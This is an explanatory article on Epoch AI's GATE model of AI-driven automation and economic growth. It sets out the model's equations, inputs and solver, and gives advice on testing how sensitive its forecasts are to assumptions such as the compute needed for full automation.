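# How Epoch AI's GATE model responds to its automation and economic inputs

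## How the GATE model turns investment into automation and growth

GATE, short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, is a computer simulation of how advances in AI could change the world economy. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, released it in March 2025 with a technical paper, documentation and an interactive web page (the "sandbox") where anyone can change the inputs and see how the curves change. GATE is an integrated assessment model, meaning that it joins a technical process, in this case the build-up of computing power, to a model of the economy so that each affects the other. Climate economists have long used such models to connect emissions with growth.

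Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues (2025) set out the model's mathematics in *GATE*. They built the model to give economists and AI researchers one explicit set of assumptions to argue about. Much of the automation step follows Tom Davidson's 2023 report on how fast AI might take off. Erdil and colleagues combined it with a detailed account of chip and software progress, and with a growth model in which investment responds to the gains that AI will bring.

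In the launch post, also titled *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI reported that in early runs, investment in computing could exceed 10% of world output, about fifty times its level at the time, and growth during automation would be 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3% a year. Most tasks became automatable within two decades, even on assumptions that Epoch AI considered conservative. Epoch AI also acknowledged in the post that the default run immediately puts 20% of world output into AI, which did not happen in 2025. Its documentation accordingly describes the outputs as conditional on their assumptions, and as more useful for broad patterns than for numbers. The interesting question is therefore how the outputs respond when one of GATE's more than forty inputs changes.

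### From spending to effective compute

Each year a single imagined decision-maker, the planner, divides the world's output among five uses: consumption, computing hardware, research on better hardware, research on better software, and ordinary capital such as buildings and machines. Hardware and the two kinds of research all add to effective compute, which is the amount of computation available after an adjustment for better algorithms:

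$$C(t) = \tilde{Q}(t)\,S(t)$$

Here $\tilde{Q}$ is the number of operations that the world's AI chips can usefully perform in a year, and $S$ is the number of early-2025 operations that one operation is now worth. $S$ starts at 1. If algorithms become twice as good, $S$ doubles, which has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. The unit is the effective floating-point operation, or eFLOP.

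The stock of chips $Q$ grows with purchases and shrinks with wear:

$$\dot{Q} = I_q H - \delta_Q Q$$

$I_q$ is the part of hardware spending that turns into chips (a separate formula makes fast expansion disproportionately expensive), $H$ is the number of operations per year that a dollar buys, and $\delta_Q$ is the yearly loss rate, 30%. Erdil and colleagues base the starting value of $H$, about $10^{18}$, on Nvidia's H100 chip, which performs roughly $10^{15}$ operations a second and cost about 40,000 dollars. $\tilde{Q}$ and $Q$ are practically equal for small stocks and differ noticeably only when computing is so vast that it nears the limit on how much heat the Earth can shed.

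Research raises $H$ and $S$ by one and the same law. For software it reads:

$$\frac{\dot{S}}{S} = \theta_S\,S^{-\phi_S}\,\left(I_S^{RD}\right)^{\lambda_S}\,\Lambda_S(S)$$

The exponent $\lambda_S$ sets how much extra research spending $I_S^{RD}$ speeds up progress, and $\phi_S$ sets how much past progress slows it down. Their ratio, $\lambda/\phi$, measures the returns to research. The constant $\theta_S$ calibrates the equation to current growth, which Epoch AI puts at 70% a year for software and 27.5% for hardware. The last factor, $\Lambda_S$, falls from 1 to 0 as algorithms approach an assumed ceiling. With the default $\lambda$ of 0.14, doubling the research budget raises the growth rate by only about a tenth in the short run ($2^{0.14} \approx 1.10$).

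Research on algorithms makes every chip already in place more effective, while research on chip design improves only the chips people buy afterwards.

### From effective compute to automatable tasks

The planner then splits effective compute between training AI systems and running them. Training compute accumulates over time: $\dot{C}_T = D$, where $D$ is the amount that goes to training each year and $C_T$ is the size of the largest training run. The model therefore treats all training worldwide as one continuous run. Erdil and colleagues justify this by arguing that training budgets grow exponentially, so the latest additions far outweigh everything before them.

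The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin, who tried the sandbox for their podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, accepted the model's adding-up but not its assumption of a single training run. Because competing laboratories duplicate one another's training, Benzell would divide the training figures by five. That is only 0.7 of an order of magnitude (OOM, a factor of ten), and he conceded that it might mean a delay of no more than a year.

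A trained system can also do harder tasks if it computes for longer when it runs. GATE represents this with a multiplier on training compute:

$$C_{T+\iota} = C_T \cdot \iota_{\max}^{1/m}$$

By default, $\iota_{\max}$ is $10^5$ and $m$ is 2, so running an AI longer can raise its capability by as much as increasing training compute by up to 2.5 orders of magnitude. The capability measure $C_{T+\iota}$ determines which tasks AI can do.

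All the work in the economy lies on a line from 0 to 1, in order of how much compute it takes to automate. The automatable share $f$ depends on three inputs: a starting share $f_{\text{init}}$, the full-automation requirement $T$ (the effective training compute at which AI can do every economically useful task) and the FLOP gap $\Delta$ (the distance in OOMs between the compute at which automation starts to rise and $T$). With $x = \log_{10} C_{T+\iota}$ and $\tau = \log_{10} T$, the function is

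$$f = \begin{cases} f_{\text{init}} & x \le \tau - \Delta \\[4pt] f_{\text{init}} + (1-f_{\text{init}})\,\dfrac{x-(\tau-\Delta)}{\Delta} & \tau-\Delta < x \le \tau \\[4pt] 1 & x > \tau \end{cases}$$

In GATE, no work is automated at first as compute grows. After that, each tenfold increase in compute automates the same additional share of work until none is left to automate.

Users of the sandbox do not set $\Delta$ itself. They set the FLOP gap fraction, which is $\Delta$ divided by the distance in OOMs from the largest training run of early 2025 to $T$. That run was $5 \times 10^{25}$ eFLOP and the default $T$ is $10^{36.5}$, a distance of 10.8 OOMs, so the default fraction of 0.55 makes the gap 5.9 OOMs. The rest is arithmetic on the published equations:

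| Point on the curve | Capability needed ($C_{T+\iota}$) | Training run needed, with full use of longer running | Rise above the early-2025 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share starts to rise above 10% | $10^{30.6}$ | $10^{28.1}$ | 2.4 OOMs |
| Half of tasks automatable | $10^{33.2}$ | $10^{30.7}$ | 5.0 OOMs |
| All tasks automatable | $10^{36.5}$ | $10^{34.0}$ | 8.3 OOMs |

Between the top and bottom rows each factor of ten adds about 15 percentage points.

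Benzell complained that nothing in particular justifies this shape, and he is right about that. Erdil and colleagues say they chose it because it is easy to work with, and that any other function would fit into the framework. The shape has two sharp corners, although Benzell and Fradkin call it a sigmoid, which is a smooth S-curve. It also treats physical and mental work alike. An AI system that reaches the right level of compute can lay bricks as readily as it can write contracts, with no allowance for building the robot. Epoch AI lists this among the reasons for distrusting exact figures.

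Benzell also had "no idea" where the 10% starting share came from. Erdil and colleagues do justify it in the paper, though not strongly. Spending on computing had reached about 0.1% of world output by the 2000s, and GATE's production equations reproduce that spending if a tenth of tasks can be automated. They also cite a study by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who found a net change of about 10% in the task content of production between 1987 and 2017. The 10% share is best read as a calibration device, since with a starting share of zero, compute for running AI would have no value at the start of the simulation.

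### From AI workers to output, and back to investment

The ability to do a task produces nothing until someone runs the system. The number of AI workers on task $i$ is the compute that the planner gives to the task, divided by the compute needed to match one human at it for a year:

$$N_i = \frac{C_{I,i}}{R_i}, \qquad R_i = \max\left(1, \frac{f^{-1}(i)}{C_T}\right)^{m} \times 10^{\gamma_0+\gamma_1 i}$$

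The right-hand factor is the minimum compute needed to perform a task. It ranges from $10^{15}$ operations a year for the easiest task, for which Erdil and colleagues had early character-recognition software in mind, to $10^{24}$ for the hardest, somewhat above one estimate of the computation in a human brain. The left-hand factor is a penalty for tasks that the trained system can perform only by running for longer. Here $f^{-1}(i)$ is the training compute at which task $i$ needs no extra running time. The penalty reaches its maximum of $10^5$ for tasks that are only just feasible, so a task can become automatable years before it is worth automating.

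GATE starts with $10^{28}$ eFLOP a year for running AI. If each AI worker used the minimum compute its task requires, that would supply over a trillion workers for a task a tenth of the way along the line from easiest to hardest, but only ten thousand for the hardest task.

Human and AI workers are interchangeable within any task that AI can do, so the labour on such a task is $L_i + N_i$, where $L_i$ is the number of humans. On every other task it is $L_i$ alone. An aggregator then combines all tasks into one quantity of effective labour. The paper writes this quantity as $T(t)$, which invites confusion with the full-automation requirement, so call it $E$, with $E_i$ for the labour on task $i$:

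$$E = \left(\int_0^1 E_i^{\rho}\,di\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho < 0$$

The substitution parameter $\rho$ measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another. The lower it is, the more the scarcest tasks limit the combined result. Its default is −0.65.

Output, the gross world product (GWP), comes from effective labour, ordinary capital $K$ and an optional fixed factor $F$ such as land:

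$$Y = A\,E^{\,1-\alpha-\mu}\,K^{\alpha}\,F^{\mu}$$

In the default run, the capital share $\alpha$ is 0.35 and $\mu$ is 0, so land drops out and effective labour has an exponent of 0.65. General productivity, $A$, stays constant, so AI in GATE adds workers but does not lead to better machines or medicines. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that this may make their growth figures too low.

The last tasks to be automated have a large effect on how far output can grow. Suppose that capital is fixed, no human changes task, and AI supplies unlimited labour on half of all tasks. At the default values, output doubles but can rise no further, because the other half of the tasks still depend on people. With unlimited labour on 90% of tasks, the limit is a tenfold rise. In the default setting, workers move freely to tasks that AI cannot yet do, which raises these limits but does not remove them. The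 limit disappears only when AI can do 100% of tasks, because investment can then expand every kind of labour.

Part of the new output goes back into chips and research, and the loop begins again. How large a part is the planner's decision. The planner looks ahead over the whole future and picks the plan that maximises

$$\int_0^{\infty} u\big(c(t)\big)\,e^{-(\beta-g_L)t}\,dt, \qquad u(c)=\frac{c^{1-\eta}-1}{1-\eta}$$

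subject to the condition that consumption and the four kinds of investment add up to no more than output. Here $c$ is consumption per person and $u$ is the welfare that it brings. The discount rate $\beta$, 5% a year, sets how much less the household cares about later years, and $g_L$ is population growth. The parameter $\eta$ sets how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer: at the default of 1.45, someone whose consumption has doubled gets only 37% as much from one more dollar. No formula gives the best plan, so a numerical solver searches for it, with some risk of error.

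The planner stands in for thousands of firms, governments and savers. Erdil and colleagues used it to avoid guessing how AI markets will work. By default, the planner knows in advance how much compute automation will take and captures every benefit of research, including those that would otherwise go to a firm's competitors. These assumptions give it a strong reason to invest enormously on the first day, which produces the unrealistic figure of 20% of world output. Optional settings relax both assumptions.

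### What a sensitivity test can watch

A sensitivity test changes one input and compares the runs. Among the curves that GATE produces, five outputs matter most here.

- **Onset** is the moment when the automatable share first rises above its starting value, 10% by default.
- **The date of 50% automation** is the moment when AI becomes able to do half of all tasks.
- **The date of full automation** is the moment when AI is able to do all tasks in the model, whether or not it yet does them.
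- **Growth on the way** is the yearly growth of GWP up to full automation, including its peak.
- **Growth afterwards** is the rate once AI can do everything. Epoch AI warns that GATE probably predicts this period poorly. Training, for instance, drops to zero because there is nothing left to automate.

The three dates mark when AI becomes able to automate tasks, but growth depends on AI being used. A change that makes AI expensive to run could therefore flatten the growth curve while leaving all three dates nearly the same. The dates can also move separately. For example, a higher starting share tilts the sloping part of the automation function without moving either end, so it brings the halfway point nearer but doesn't change the compute needed for onset or full automation.

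### Direct and indirect channels

One way to sort the inputs is to change one at a time while holding the planner's decisions fixed at those of a finished run. Spending on each purpose in each year stays the same, as does the split of compute between training and running AI. If an automation date still moves, the input directly affects either how compute translates into automation or how compute accumulates.

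Many inputs don't change any dates when the plan is held fixed. The substitution parameter, for example, doesn't appear in the equations for chips, research, training or the automatable share, so changing it under a fixed plan changes output but not the dates. The capital share, the discount rate and $\eta$ also leave the dates unchanged. These inputs can affect the dates only indirectly, by changing how much output there is to invest or how the planner chooses to use it.

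| Input | Default | Permitted range | Channel to the dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-automation requirement $T$ | $10^{36.5}$ eFLOP | $10^{33}$ to $10^{41}$ | Direct |
| FLOP gap fraction | 0.55 | 0.4 to 0.8 | Direct for onset and 50%; indirect for full automation |
| Starting automatable share | 10% | 5% to 20% | Direct for 50%; otherwise indirect |
| Largest training run, early 2025 | $5\times10^{25}$ eFLOP | $2\times10^{25}$ to $2\times10^{26}$ | Direct |
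| Longest useful running, $\iota_{\max}$ | $10^5$ | $10^3$ to $10^7$ | Direct |
| OOMs of running worth one OOM of training, $m$ | 2 | 1 to 4 | Direct |
| Returns to hardware research | 5.2 | Estimates of 4.3 to 7.1 | Direct |
| Returns to software research | 1.25 | Estimates of 0.5 to 3 | Direct |
| Ceiling on hardware efficiency | $10^{23}$ FLOP/year per dollar | $10^{21}$ to $10^{25}$ | Direct |
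| Ceiling on software efficiency | $10^4$ | 50 to $10^8$ | Direct |
| Steepness of chip adjustment costs | 4 | 3 to 5 | Direct |
| Chip adjustment timescale | 2 years | 1 to 4 | Direct |
| Heat limit on computing | $2\times10^{38}$ FLOP/year | $8.6\times10^{34}$ to $5\times10^{41}$ | Direct |
| Yearly running cost, easiest task | $10^{15}$ FLOP | $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ | Indirect |
| Extra running cost, easiest to hardest task | 9 OOMs | 7 to 11 | Indirect |
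| Substitution parameter $\rho$ | −0.65 | −5 to −0.2 | Indirect |
| Movement of workers between tasks | Free | Free or none | Indirect |
| Capital share $\alpha$ | 0.35 | 0.2 to 0.6 | Indirect |
| Share of the fixed factor $\mu$ | 0 | 0 to 0.3 | Indirect |
| Discount rate $\beta$ | 5% a year | 3% to 7% | Indirect |
| Relative risk aversion $\eta$ | 1.45 | 1 to 6 | Indirect |
| R&D wedge (optional; lowers the return the planner sees on research) | 8 when on | 2 to 20 | Indirect |

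The table gives the paper's ranges, except for the returns to research, where it gives the estimates Epoch AI draws on. The paper and the documentation sometimes differ. For example, the software ceiling can be anywhere from 100 to $10^{12}$ in the documentation, and the paper's separate values of $\lambda$ and $\phi$ imply much lower returns to research than the documentation's 5.2 and 1.25.

The FLOP gap fraction affects the results through both channels. Fradkin lowered it from 55% to 40% in the sandbox. Under the model's equations, this raises the capability at which automation begins from $10^{30.6}$ to $10^{32.2}$ but doesn't change the capability required for full automation. In the default run, world growth was 23% in 2027. After the change, the surge came in 2028, and full automation also arrived "a bit later". Unless solver error was responsible, the delay in full automation must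 have come through investment, because less automation in the early years left less output to invest in compute.

Full automation needs a training run more than eight OOMs above that of early 2025. Doubling the money spent on chips adds at most 0.3 OOMs to the chips bought that year, and less after adjustment costs, while the permitted range of $T$ is eight OOMs wide. Even without running the model, these figures suggest that an input such as the discount rate, which acts through the indirect channel, would have to change the planner's behaviour drastically or for a long time to shift the date of full automation as far as a plausible change in $T$ does. Epoch AI's documentation supports this inference, since the inputs it names as mattering most ($T$, the FLOP gap fraction, and the returns to hardware and software research) all have a direct channel.

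Benzell would go further and remove the planner. He thinks the welfare function only sets the saving rate in GATE, and does so confusingly. He would let users set the saving rate themselves, since governments can raise or lower saving by running deficits or launching a crash programme. This would make the indirect channel easier to see. But it would not quite replace the planner, because someone must still decide how to divide savings among chips, research and ordinary capital, and how much compute to use for training. In Epoch AI's early runs, the planner moved a lot of money from ordinary capital into chip factories and data centres before AI had produced much, and a saving rate alone would not determine whether that shift happens.

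## How to run a sensitivity test on GATE and when to trust it

Epoch AI says the four GATE inputs that matter most are $T$, the FLOP gap fraction, the returns to hardware research, and the returns to software research. This list is the closest thing to an official ranking of the inputs. It comes from a short answer in the documentation's FAQ, and Epoch AI bases it on "our experience with the model".

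The people who built GATE have run it many times, so their impression deserves some weight. But Epoch AI gives no figures with the ranking and doesn't specify whether the four inputs matter most for the dates of automation, for growth or for investment. It promises a sensitivity analysis to clarify this, but as of 29 November 2026, twenty months after GATE's release, the analysis was still only planned.

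### What Epoch AI and others have published

In the launch post, *GATE*, Epoch AI said it would publish a technical paper on the model's predictions "in the near future", but none seems to have appeared. Epoch AI's economic research page, *Economic impact of AI*, shows ten items from May to October 2026, none of them about GATE. In its report on its work in 2025, Epoch AI (2026) wrote that further work on GATE would involve calibrating it with real-world data and adjusting its equations and parameters to produce realistic predictions, but the report's plans for 2026 don't mention that work. By contrast, the 2023 model from which GATE takes much of its automation step came with a basic sensitivity analysis, and the main sliders on that model's web page control the five most influential inputs.

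The closest substitute for a sensitivity test on GATE is a newsletter article, *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025). Potlogea and Ho switched on the model's optional settings, some individually and some together, and reported how investment and growth changed. They concluded that the predictions are sensitive to key inputs, though less than they had first believed. They did not rank the inputs.

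Outsiders can't easily do this themselves. In February 2026 the code was still private, or shared with a handful of collaborators. A researcher at Epoch AI that month asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to rebuild GATE and its web page from the published material. The rebuilt page worked, but its growth rates were far too low. They started at 5–6% a year, fell to 3% as automation advanced, and returned to 5–6% around full automation. No public code or independent replication seems to exist.

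*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, recommends open data and independent replication before governments base policy on AGI forecasts and scenarios, especially when the organisation producing them has links to AI laboratories or their funders. This applies to GATE because Epoch AI has done paid work for OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, complained that he couldn't tell how much many of its details mattered, such as whether it included the compute used for running AI. The published equations give part of the answer. At the default settings, running AI systems for longer reduces the size of the training run needed for full automation by 2.5 OOMs. Training compute for leading models has been growing four- to fivefold a year, according to *Artificial General Intelligence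 Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. At that pace, and without better algorithms, 2.5 OOMs is roughly four years of growth.

### How the solver finds a plan

Other questions require simulations, so the solver's reliability matters. The solver uses gradient descent to search for the planner's best plan. It starts with a guess, calculates which small changes would raise the household's lifetime welfare, makes them, and repeats.

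Each year, the plan sets four shares of output and one share of compute. Output has five uses and compute has two, but the last share of each is whatever remains. Over 160 yearly steps, the program therefore has 800 numbers to adjust. It reports only the first 80 years. Without the other 80, the planner would have little reason to invest near the end of the reported period, since nothing after it would count. Epoch AI found that going beyond 160 years made a negligible difference.

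The program also divides the continuous range of tasks into discrete points. It uses 20 points to distribute AI workers, and 100 points to distribute human workers and add up all the labour. Each of the 20 points represents 5% of tasks, or about a third of an order of magnitude of compute at the default settings. Together with the yearly time steps, this limits the precision of the results, so a shift of a few months in the date of full automation means very little.

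The search ends after a set number of rounds, or when further small changes to the plan would hardly raise welfare. It can therefore stop too early, or settle on a plan that is better than similar plans but worse than a very different one. This affects dates more than welfare, because plans near the best one can have noticeably different spending but nearly equal welfare, and the search may end at any of them. If the date moves by two years after someone changes an input, the input may be responsible, or the search may have stopped at a different plan.

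### Checks on the solver

GATE has two built-in sanity checks. The first solves the problem again under a much simpler rule, with one fixed set of decisions for the years before automation, another for partial automation, and so on. All of these simple plans are also available to the full solver, so if one of them gives higher welfare than the full solver's plan, the solver has failed.

The second check looks for solver errors at very high consumption. Under the default welfare function, a thousandfold rise in consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar by a factor of about 22,000. The function is then so flat that the solver gets hardly any signal from the years when people are extremely rich. The program therefore replaces the function above some level of consumption with a logarithmic one, under which the same rise cuts the value by a factor of only 1,000. It solves the problem again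 and scores the new plan with the original function. If the new plan scores higher than the first, the flatness probably kept the solver from finding the best plan.

Both checks can expose a bad plan, but passing them doesn't prove that a plan is the best one.

Any user can also change the settings slightly and see whether the results change a lot, a check that Epoch AI suggested in an older version of the documentation. If a run with a FLOP gap fraction of 0.40 puts full automation three years later than runs with 0.39 and 0.41, the solver is the likely cause, because nothing in the equations would explain such a spike. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, Fradkin lowered the fraction to 40% and full automation came slightly later. Two neighbouring runs would make that result easier to interpret. Smooth results wouldn't prove that the solver is right, because it could make a similar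 mistake in all three runs.

A user can check a new simulation with a rough calculation. Suppose the user lowers $T$ by one OOM, from $10^{36.5}$ to $10^{35.5}$. With full use of longer running, full automation now needs a training run of $10^{33}$ eFLOP instead of $10^{34}$. If the planner changed nothing, full automation would come when training passed $10^{33}$ eFLOP in the original run. If the new simulation gives a very different date, either the planner has changed its spending, which should be visible in the investment curves, or the solver has gone wrong.

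Some failures are obvious. With extreme settings, the search may not converge, in which case the sandbox usually shows an error warning. In one of Greenblatt's runs, the simulation never finished.

### Three inputs that need extra care

Epoch AI asks users to be especially careful with the substitution parameter $\rho$, relative risk aversion $\eta$ and the FLOP gap, but these are among the inputs that a sensitivity test most needs to vary. Epoch AI lists the FLOP gap, expressed as the gap fraction, among the most important inputs. Much of the dispute about explosive growth concerns the bottlenecks that $\rho$ represents, and $\eta$ affects how readily the planner gives up current consumption for later consumption.

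$\rho$ can cause numerical problems in the sum that combines the labour on all tasks. At the default of −0.65, a task with a thousand times as much labour as another contributes about 1% as much to the sum. At −5, the lower end of the permitted range, it contributes $10^{-15}$ as much, which gives the solver almost no information about how to adjust labour on abundant tasks. Values just below zero cause a different problem because the formula also contains the exponent $1/\rho$, which becomes very large in magnitude.

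Large values of $\eta$ make the welfare function extremely flat at high consumption. At $\eta = 6$, the top of the recommended range, a thousandfold rise in consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar by a factor of $10^{18}$. Values very close to 1 can also disrupt the search. Epoch AI advises staying within the recommended ranges, but the range for $\eta$ begins at exactly 1, so following this advice doesn't fully prevent problems at the lower end.

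Setting the FLOP gap fraction below its permitted range makes automation jump from year to year. Even at 0.4, which is within the range, each tenfold increase in compute automates about 21% of all tasks, compared with 15% at the default. If capability rises tenfold or more in a year, the model gets most of the way to full automation in four or five yearly steps.

For all three inputs, the results at the ends of the range need the most checking, and these are the results a sensitivity test usually reports.

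### A sound order of work

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), which presents a different model of an automated economy, is a useful example of method. Its experiments start from a fixed baseline and vary one lever at a time, and the results are averages over many runs with different random numbers. A separate analysis then varies the free inputs together to find out how much of the spread in the main results comes from each. GATE has no random numbers to average over, so slightly changed settings have to take their place. Otherwise the same approach would work:

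1. **Choose the output before running anything.** "The year in which AI becomes able to do all tasks" is a usable choice. Peak growth is a poor one if the peak falls near full automation, where Epoch AI itself distrusts the model. Some runs may not reach full automation within the 80 reported years, and the user should count these instead of dropping them.
2. **Record every setting.** This includes the optional ones, which can make the simulation especially unstable, and the date of the run. The paper and the documentation disagree about some research inputs, so "default settings" isn't a sufficient description.
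3. **Vary one input over its whole range**, at five or more values. With only the two ends, a bend in the response or a solver error can go unnoticed.
4. **Vary inputs in pairs.** The 22 inputs listed in the previous section form 231 pairs, and a grid of five values by five for each would take 5,775 runs. For Epoch AI's four favourites there are only six pairs and 150 runs, which a patient person could do in the sandbox.
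5. **Sample all the important inputs jointly**, drawing each from a distribution that reflects the evidence. This takes hundreds or thousands of runs, so in practice it needs the code.

The sandbox offers ready-made bundles with every input at its 5th or 95th percentile, but these can't replace the last step. If the four inputs on Epoch AI's list were independent, the chance that all of them lay beyond their 95th percentiles would be about 1 in 160,000. Such a bundle is much more extreme than the 95th percentile of the results. (Even so, Greenblatt found the 95th-percentile scenario much less aggressive than his own median expectation, so his disagreement with GATE is about more than the settings.)

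A joint sample also should not treat all inputs as independent. If the gap fraction is held fixed, changing $T$ also changes the size of the gap in OOMs. Similarly, one of Epoch AI's arguments about the ceiling on software efficiency compares a requirement of about $10^{36}$ with the computation a human brain does in 30 years, about $10^{24}$, which leaves room for 12 OOMs of improvement. On that argument, a higher $T$ implies a higher ceiling.

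### What one-at-a-time tests miss

Some inputs matter only in combination. The heat limit on computing is one of them, as the published equations show. If the limit is at the bottom of its range, $8.6\times10^{34}$ operations a year, and algorithms are 100 times as good as in early 2025, the world can perform at most $8.6\times10^{36}$ eFLOP a year. At the default $T$, full automation needs a training run of $10^{34}$ eFLOP, which takes a few hours at that capacity, so the limit hardly matters. With $T$ at $10^{41}$, the top of its range, the run needs $10^{38.5}$ eFLOP and takes about 37 years. It would take about four months if algorithms were 10,000 times as good instead. Someone who varied only the heat limit would see almost no effect on the date of full automation and would wrongly conclude that the limit is unimportant.

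The R&D wedge and the planner's uncertainty about how far automation can go may also interact in the published simulations. Potlogea and Ho report that AI investment in 2025 is 24% of GWP in the default run. Switching on the wedge barely changes this figure, but adding the uncertainty as well lowers it to about 15%. They don't report the result for uncertainty alone. If that is also 15%, the wedge adds nothing, but if it is 20%, the two settings reinforce each other and a test of the wedge alone would understate its effect.

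### Wide ranges and steep responses

An input can rank high because nobody knows its value, or because even a small change in it has a large effect. The following example is invented and has nothing to do with GATE's real numbers. Suppose that the number of years until full automation is

$$Y = 20 + 1.5a + 10b + 4cd$$

and that all four inputs are 0 by default. The last column assumes that each input is independent and equally likely to lie anywhere in its range.

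| Invented input | Range | Effect of raising it by 0.1 | Spread when varied alone | Share of the variance in a joint sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | −4 to 4 | 0.15 years | 12 years | 79% |
| $b$ | −0.2 to 0.2 | 1 year | 4 years | 9% |
| $c$ and $d$ | −1 to 1 each | None | None | 12%, all from their combination |

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* uses a Sobol analysis, which splits the variance of the results (how widely they scatter) among the inputs and their combinations. The input $a$ accounts for the most variance because its range is so wide, although $b$ has a much steeper effect. $c$ and $d$ seem irrelevant when tested one at a time, but together they can move the date by four years in either direction and account for more of the variance than $b$.

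New evidence could also change this ranking without any change to the model. If it narrowed the range of $a$ to between −1 and 1, the spread for $a$ would fall from 12 years to 3, and $b$ would rank above it. Steepness is harder to compare across inputs because it depends on each input's units. A change of 0.1 is tiny for $T$, which is measured in OOMs, but is a quarter of the gap fraction's permitted range.

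Epoch AI's list of four inputs doesn't separate how widely an input can vary from how strongly the model responds to a given change in it. The permitted range of $T$ covers eight orders of magnitude, whereas the estimates for the returns to hardware research run only from 4.3 to 7.1, so $T$ could be on the list mostly because its value is poorly known.

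## The effective compute needed for full automation

The range of $T$ is wide, but $T$ would be an important input even if the range were narrow. Each OOM added to $T$ means the world must pay for a training run ten times larger before AI can do every task. If past growth continues, simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how many years each tenfold increase takes. But GATE's planner doesn't have to follow past growth, and at the default settings it can cover more than a quarter of the distance to $T$ in the first year.

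### From orders of magnitude to years

At the default $T$, and with full use of longer running, the training run must grow by 8.3 OOMs from its size in early 2025. The required growth falls to 4.8 OOMs if $T$ is $10^{33}$, the lowest permitted value, and rises to 12.8 OOMs if $T$ is $10^{41}$, the highest.

The number of years depends on how fast effective training compute grows, through both more physical compute and better algorithms. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.70 OOMs a year. (Epoch AI gives 4.4-fold annual growth for AI models in general since 2010, which would add about half a year to the middle estimate below.) For algorithmic progress, Epoch AI starts GATE at 70% a year, or 0.23 OOMs, which is at the cautious end of the evidence it cites.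 Ho and colleagues estimate that the efficiency of language model algorithms doubles every eight months, which is 0.45 OOMs a year.

Fivefold annual growth may not last. Epoch AI found that frontier training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, and that runs longer than about nine months probably aren't worthwhile. On current trends, developers will reach that limit around 2027. If runs then stopped getting longer, growth would slow to 3.6-fold a year unless developers made up the difference with more chips. But the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year. Compute at OpenAI and Anthropic has grown faster than the total supply, and Epoch AI expects the growth of the top laboratories to depend more directly on chip production once they hold a much larger share of the world's compute.

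The table converts the distances into years from early 2025, with growth held fixed. None of the figures comes from a GATE simulation.

| $T$ | Growth needed in the training run | Slow: chips 2.5×, algorithms 1.7× a year (0.63 OOMs) | Middle: compute 5×, algorithms 1.7× (0.93 OOMs) | Fast: compute 5×, algorithms 2.8× (1.15 OOMs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{33}$ | 4.8 OOMs | 7.6 years | 5.2 years | 4.2 years |
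| $10^{36.5}$ | 8.3 OOMs | 13.2 years | 8.9 years | 7.2 years |
| $10^{41}$ | 12.8 OOMs | 20.4 years | 13.8 years | 11.1 years |

Here, changing $T$ by one order of magnitude shifts the date of full automation by 10 to 19 months, and moving across the full range of $T$ shifts it by 7 to 13 years. At the default $T$, switching from the slow growth rate to the fast one brings the date forward by 6 years.

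The bottom row is too optimistic on these trends. Its slow and fast columns require algorithms to improve by 4.7 and 5.0 OOMs, but GATE's default ceiling is 4 OOMs. Algorithmic progress in GATE also slows well before it reaches the ceiling.

### What the planner changes

GATE starts with $10^{28}$ eFLOP a year for running AI systems, 200 times the size of the largest training run. The published equations don't prevent the planner from moving all this compute into training at once. If it did, the training run would reach about $10^{28}$ eFLOP after a year, a gain of 2.3 orders of magnitude.

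The move would reduce output very little. If the planner kept just 1% of the running compute, that would still support about 12 billion AI workers on the hardest task AI can do at the start, more than three times the human workforce.

Epoch AI derived the figure of $10^{28}$ from estimates that the world's AI chips could perform $10^{29}$ or more operations a year. It lowered these estimates because not all of this compute could realistically go to training. Across the permitted range for this input, $10^{27}$ to $10^{29}$, the first-year gain varies from 1.3 to 3.3 orders of magnitude.

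No real company could make this move, because the chips belong to many owners. Even the top laboratories Epoch AI looked at lack access to much of the world's AI compute. The model's planner owns all the chips, so it gets in one year the compute that laboratories can get only by slowly buying or renting a larger share.

The planner can also do this only once, because when nearly all compute already goes to training, the training run can't keep growing faster than total compute. If the planner gains 2.3 OOMs in the first year and growth then follows the slow rate in the table, which is tied to chip sales, the remaining 6.0 OOMs take another 9.5 years. The total is then 10.5 years instead of 13.2.

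Adjustment costs limit how many more chips extra spending buys. The planner initially spends about 20% of world output on AI. If all of it went to chips, it would be 110 times GATE's starting figure of 200 billion dollars a year. But with a starting stock of $10^{28}$ operations a year, the formula for adjustment costs gives only about four times as many new chips in the first year, or 0.6 OOMs.

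The jump is 2.3 OOMs whatever $T$ is. It covers almost half the distance to $T$ when $T$ is $10^{33}$, but less than a fifth when $T$ is $10^{41}$. So it brings all the dates forward without changing the differences between them much, provided the planner makes the jump in every case. With a very high $T$, the planner might wait, since the payoff is further away.

After the first year, two opposing effects change how many years each OOM of $T$ adds. Once automation gets going, output grows and the planner has more to invest, so later OOMs should take less time than earlier ones, and each would add fewer years than in the table. But a higher $T$ also takes the training run into a range where better chips and algorithms are harder to find, which would make each OOM add more years. Epoch AI's promised sensitivity analysis could show which effect is larger.

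### Longer running acts like a lower requirement

Because longer running multiplies capability by up to $\iota_{\max}^{1/m}$, AI can do every task once

$$C_T > \frac{T}{\iota_{\max}^{1/m}},$$

so, as far as feasibility is concerned, a better trade-off between running and training does the same as a lower $T$. In OOMs, the reduction is $\log_{10}\iota_{\max}$ divided by $m$:

| Longest useful running, $\iota_{\max}$ | $m=1$ | $m=2$ | $m=4$ |
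|---|---|---|---|
| $10^3$ | 3 OOMs | 1.5 OOMs | 0.75 OOMs |
| $10^5$ | 5 OOMs | 2.5 OOMs | 1.25 OOMs |
| $10^7$ | 7 OOMs | 3.5 OOMs | 1.75 OOMs |

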